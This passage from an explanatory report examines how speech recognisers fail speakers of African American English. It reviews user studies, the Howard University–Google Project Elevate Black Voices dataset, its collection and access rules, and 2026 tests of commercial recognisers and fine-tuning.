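Repeated attempts can widen a gap in failure rates. Suppose one person's commands fail 35% of the time and another's 7%, and each new attempt is as likely to fail as the last. The first person's commands are five times as likely to fail once, but 25 times as likely to fail twice in a row and require a third attempt (0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, compared with 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%).

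Real failures are probably less evenly spread, since a system may fail every time on a name it can't recognise. A Gulf Coast participant said Siri calls the wrong person because it doesn't understand most of the names "with black cultural roots" in their contacts.

Users' efforts can also make a system look better than it is. If someone makes themselves understood by imitating how the assistant speaks, the company gets a recording with an accurate transcript, but it gets no recordings from people who have given up.

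It's unclear how many people give up voice technology entirely. Liang and Wassink interpret "stop using technology" as complete discontinuation, but the phrase appeared in a list of things people do when a system fails, and all the participants said they used voice technology regularly. Some may have meant that they gave up on one task or product.

Liang and Wassink do not report how many participants blamed themselves. One in Tucson described always wondering "what am I doing wrong" while recognising that the fault lay elsewhere. Another, in Atlanta, said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Their study also had no comparison group of mainstream English speakers, who presumably also repeat themselves to voice assistants, though less often.

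Despite these experiences, 62% of the Atlanta group said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition, and another 31% said they might. One willing participant also wanted to be paid.

### Driving, dictation, medical records and captions

Some first-hand accounts support Washington's warning about cars, but they do not come from AAE speakers. For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh who had had bad experiences with voice assistants. Most were Indian or Asian American, and one identified as Black American. A Chinese American participant described being lost while Siri failed to understand, and called the experience "very dangerous and confusing". Others described fear or unease when using navigation apps.

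Neither Washington nor Wenzel and Kaufman measured the risk to drivers, and neither did the studies of Black users. Researchers could measure it in a driving simulator by varying the assistant's error rate and recording how long drivers look away from the road. Repeating a command probably takes some attention, but the effect on crashes would also depend on how drivers respond to an error. Typing the address while moving could be more dangerous than repeating it, and pulling over would be safer.

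Black users have reported problems with dictation first-hand. In the diary study, seven of the 30 participants said voice technology worked badly for messages, and three said the same of email. One sent a message that said the opposite of what they meant and wasted a lot of someone else's time. In Wenzel and Kaufman's interviews, an Indian user of Google Assistant said he missed important meetings, and was blamed for it, because the assistant had entered them incorrectly in his calendar, and he now keeps a paper journal.

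The evidence on medical care is less direct. Mengesha and colleagues write that recognition errors can harm patients, but they cite earlier work on medical malpractice and report no such case themselves. Wenzel and Kaufman cite research in which voice assistants were worse at recognising medicine names when speakers had a non-Anglo-American accent. Neither source documents harm to a patient who speaks AAE.

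Such harm could plausibly occur in medical records. On the Howard podcast, the computer scientist Legand Burge said AI could capture what a doctor says during an examination and put a summary in the patient's chart. If such a system also transcribed the patient, and made more errors on AAE, Black patients' charts could contain more mistakes. How many would depend on whether the doctor checked the summary. In AIP Publishing's account, Mengesha inferred more broadly that the errors affect fairness wherever institutions use voice technology, "including health care and employment".

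Researchers have documented a difference in caption accuracy but not its consequences. Tatman and Kasten found more errors in YouTube's captions for Black talkers, though their test included only eight Black talkers. Deaf viewers may be the most affected, since they would get a less accurate version of what Black speakers say, but none of these studies asked them.

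## The Howard speech dataset and the tests made with it

Washington and Heldreth started Project Elevate Black Voices because Black users' code-switching leaves little natural AAE in the recordings that voice products collect. Heldreth wrote in the project's announcement that Google had "made strides" in using dialect-classification software to find AAE in its recordings, but she thought the result was still insufficient.

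In the same month, Google researchers described such a classifier in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023). They first examined the transcribed voice queries that Google used for training. Only 5% came from southern states, and the classifier labelled 2% of those as AAE, so southern AAE made up about one query in a thousand.

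The researchers then used a classifier to search Google's much larger store of untranscribed queries for AAE. They had trained it on about 43 hours of AAE from CORAAL and YouTube. For contrast, they used other YouTube speech and Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The classifier picked out 8.4 million queries that sounded like AAE, or 1.8% of the store. A larger model transcribed these queries, and the team fine-tuned a recogniser on them. The recogniser's word error rate on AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while its rate on mainstream English stayed at 5.2%.

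Product recordings are therefore of some use, but the same classifier also chose the test queries, so any AAE it missed would be absent from both the training and the test. It found 94.7% of the AAE in a check of 100 queries, but only 37.1% in another check of 200. The classifier also identifies AAE by sound, so someone who kept their accent but replaced "he be working" with "he's usually working" could still count as an AAE speaker, and the recogniser would learn nothing from them about the habitual "be".

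Garg and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the southern queries alone. This narrowed the relative gap, but partly because the error rate on mainstream English rose to 5.5%. The error rate on AAE was 6.1%, slightly worse than after fine-tuning on all the queries.

### Remedies in the 2022 review

Ngueajio and Washington note that more diverse training data can reduce bias but that good recordings are expensive. Several of the remedies they review are therefore meant to make better use of existing recordings.

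One approach is meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to many accents so that it needs fewer examples of a new one. In a test on Common Voice, the best version used 25% less data and did about as well as a model trained on all of it. Common Voice consists of read sentences, so the test covers accent but leaves out most of the distinctive features of AAE grammar.

Another remedy alters the speaker's voice. Researchers trained a recogniser on CORAAL recordings and on copies in which software had kept the words but changed the voice to resemble a different group's. They penalised the recogniser for treating the original and the copy differently. One version improved accuracy and fairness, although Ngueajio and Washington point out that people could easily tell the copies were fake. CORAAL's interviewees are African American, so the experiment could reduce differences among them, such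 as between men and women, but couldn't test the gap with white speakers. Changing the voice can't add grammar that the original speaker didn't use, so a company with few recordings of the habitual "be" would still need more.

### How the team collected the recordings

Project lead Lucretia Williams and her team held eight events around the country, according to Howard University's *Howard Researcher Lucretia Williams and Industry Partners Explore Artificial Intelligence's Bias*. Black panellists who lived and worked in each city discussed Black culture and AI with the audience, who could ask what would happen to their data. By September 2024 the team had visited Atlanta, Baltimore and Washington, DC, and planned to go to Houston, Alabama and New Orleans. The team also worked with other HBCUs and Black churches.

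At the end of each event, the team invited people to record answers to ten questions a day for three weeks. To encourage people to use their natural dialect, the team kept the questions informal and made many of them about Black communities. In one, the team asked participants to talk for a minute or so about their favourite home cooking. David Green, who advised the team on dialect, said in Heldreth's announcement that AAE is "not something people always want to share, at least not consciously".

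Washingtonian magazine reported in August 2025 that more than 530 people from 32 states took part and that each received up to $599. The 600 hours come to about 68 minutes per person. Answering all 210 questions for a minute each would have taken three and a half hours, so most people must have skipped many questions or kept their answers short.

The dataset averages only about 17 speakers per state, which isn't many for studying regional differences. Washington told The Hilltop that "we didn't get everything". The team is setting up a consortium to record more people, including in states with smaller Black populations, such as Arizona.

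It's also unclear how natural the speech is. Participants were talking to a device, and Black adults in Michelle Cohn's experiment slowed down when addressing an assistant, though answering a Howard researcher's question about cooking is different from asking Siri for directions. A linguist could check by counting AAE features in a sample of the answers, as Koenecke and colleagues did with CORAAL.

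A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. Green and other AAE experts at Howard worked with the project's transcription vendors, and he stressed the need for guides to "the nuances and differences of Black speech". Such guides could stop transcribers from standardising AAE grammar. Williams told Washingtonian that published quotes from her own interviews sometimes lose an "-ed", which she blames on transcription software.

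The team described its experience in a case study, *Centering Black Voices* (2025), by Jazette Johnson, Williams, Jaye Nias, Saurav Aryal and Washington. Johnson, who was on the core team in the project's first year, presented it in Yokohama, Japan, according to Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

In an interview with Flannery in *AI and HU*, Williams said researchers need to spend time in a community and build trust before they ask for data. Her team paid participants, listened to their concerns at the start and sent them a newsletter once the dataset was complete. She didn't want people to feel that "you're just taking our data".

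### Ownership and access

Howard University owns the dataset and keeps it on campus servers. Google funded the project and may use the recordings in its products. In April 2025, Howard expected to make the data public within the month. It released the data in June but limited access to researchers and institutions at HBCUs, and said it would consider others later.

By August, HBCU researchers had to apply with a specific project, and Google was the only company using the recordings. Washington said she was talking with other large companies about guidelines for using them. Howard was also considering licensing the recordings, which could bring in money and add safeguards.

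Howard has good reason to be cautious, because a recording of someone's voice can identify them and a criminal could use it to make a fake. Researchers are also using the Howard dataset to study how to tell real voices from fake ones. Al-Haque, Thompson and colleagues surveyed 60 people, most of them Black, for *An Investigation into Black and Brown Communities' Engagement with Data & Technology*. Respondents were uncomfortable with organisations using their data without explicit consent, particularly for profit. The researchers recruited everyone through one community organisation's contacts or at a community event, so the survey can't show how common this view is, but it supports Howard's decision to keep control of the dataset.

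The restrictions also make the dataset harder to check. Li and colleagues could investigate the effect of recording conditions in CORAAL because anyone can download it. Most outside researchers can't look for similar problems in the Howard recordings. Apple and Amazon also can't train on them without an agreement, so people who use Siri or Alexa may see no benefit.

Howard could let outsiders check reported error rates without giving them any audio, by setting aside part of the dataset, running other people's recognisers on it and publishing the scores. Outsiders still couldn't listen for bad microphones or wrong transcripts.

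### The 2026 tests

Kennedy Gregg, Saurav Aryal and Washington used Howard recordings to test eight commercial recognisers, and presented the results on a poster in 2026. They compared AAE with what they call Standard English, taken from Common Voice, using about 200 hours of audio in total. To make the comparison fairer, they matched the two sets for length and added noise to the Common Voice clips like that in the AAE recordings. A Google award partly funded the work.

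Gregg, Aryal and Washington measured word errors and character errors, and used Google's language model BERT to estimate how closely each transcript matched the meaning of what the speaker had said. Every system did worse on African American English by every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant (adjusted p < .001). The researchers concluded that dialect contributes more to the gap than noise does.

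The results don't establish this, because the two sets differ in more than dialect and noise. People in Common Voice read prepared sentences, while the Howard participants answered spontaneously. Spontaneous speech has more false starts, repetitions and half-finished words, which adding noise to a read sentence doesn't reproduce.

Coats (2026), in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, tested Whisper on speech from the American South. Before any extra training, Whisper's error rate was 5.05% on read speech by Southern speakers in Common Voice and 18.50% on conversational interviews from 1969 to 1983. The age of the interview recordings probably explains some of the difference, but speaking style may well explain a lot of it.

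Companies may also have trained their systems on Common Voice, which is public, whereas only Google has had commercial access to the Howard recordings. If that training included the test sentences, a recogniser would look more accurate on Common Voice than it is.

The results Gregg, Aryal and Washington present compare AAE only with noisy versions of the Common Voice clips. To compare the effects of dialect and noise, they would also need to show how much noise alone raises the error rate, which they could do by testing the same clips without noise.

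The poster's large test statistics are also easy to misread. For word errors on Microsoft's Azure AI Speech, t was 74. The formula is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average error rate in each group, s is how much the rate varies between clips, and n is the number of clips. The value of t grows with the number of clips, even if the gap stays the same. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 percentage points in both groups. With 10,000 clips in each group, a t of 74 would mean a gap of about 31 points. With 50,000 clips in each, it would mean a gap of about 14.

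The calculation also treats each clip as independent, but clips from one person share a voice, a microphone and a way of speaking. A hundred clips from one speaker therefore provide less evidence than one clip each from a hundred speakers. Ngueajio and Washington's review describes a method for dealing with this, from a 2022 paper by Zhe Liu and two colleagues. In simplified form, their model is

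log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + a + b × group + speaker

Here "group" is 1 for AAE and 0 for the comparison speech, and "speaker" adjusts for how hard each person is to transcribe. The ratio of the two groups' error rates is eᵇ. In simulations, the usual method often found group differences that didn't exist.

The gap on the poster would probably remain after accounting for multiple clips from the same speaker. If each person supplied 100 clips, and a fifth of the variation in error rates came from differences between speakers, a t-statistic of 74 would fall to about 16, which is still highly significant. The more serious problem is that the test can't separate the effect of dialect from that of speaking style.

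Akomoize and colleagues tested Whisper, Amazon Transcribe and Deepgram on more than 200 hours of AAE answers to questions, presumably from the same collection. They found higher error rates than those reported for general benchmarks. This comparison is weaker than the one on the other poster because the benchmarks use different recordings, and nobody has matched them for noise or length. Akomoize's team also began fine-tuning models on the AAE speech and saw error rates fall, but they hadn't finished and gave no figures.

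For a better test, researchers could ask speakers of mainstream English the same informal questions, use the same recording set-up and transcription rules, and match the groups by age, gender and region. Both groups could also read the same sentences aloud, so that researchers could compare pronunciation separately. Researchers could also use the existing Howard recordings to check whether errors rise among participants who use more AAE features. Because those recordings come from one collection, differences between collections couldn't explain a rise. Researchers should publish each group's error rate and the uncertainty in the gap, whichever test they use.

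### How much dialect recordings help

Coats also tested whether more dialect recordings improve Whisper. He fine-tuned six sizes of the model on 344 hours of Southern interviews with 139 speakers. The largest and newest version gave these word error rates:

| Test recordings | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Southern interviews | 18.50% | 11.83% |
| CORAAL interviews | 22.99% | 19.11% |
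| Southern speakers in Common Voice | 5.05% | 6.52% |

The improvement on Southern interviews probably overstates the gain for new speakers. Coats divided the recordings by segment, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. CORAAL is a better guide because it is a separate collection. This model's error rate on CORAAL fell by about a sixth, and all six model sizes improved by between one and seven percentage points. Southern English and AAE share some pronunciation, which may explain why training on Southern English helped with AAE.

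Part of the gain may also come from a change in transcription style. Whisper tends to leave out "um" and tidy up what people say, while the fine-tuned model keeps more of the original. In one of Coats's examples, Whisper changed a man's "all I growed" to "all I grew", but the fine-tuned model kept "growed". This is an improvement for linguists, but keeping every "um" may make no difference to someone asking an assistant to play a song.

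The Howard dataset should be more useful for AAE than Southern interviews from fifty years ago, because it is larger and more recent and has about four times as many speakers. But it consists of answers to questions, and people mostly give assistants short commands. Coats's model got worse on read sentences, and Li and colleagues saw a much larger rise in errors when they fine-tuned Whisper on CORAAL and tested it on a film. Developers would need to test commands separately, and might need to use a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. When Garg and colleagues did this, errors fell on AAE without rising on mainstream English.

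Hill (2026) reports in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* that Google and Howard are using the dataset to improve speech recognition for Black users. Neither appears to have published error rates from before and after Google trained on the dataset. The half-point improvement that Garg and colleagues measured came from Google's own voice queries, and their paper was published the month the partnership was announced.
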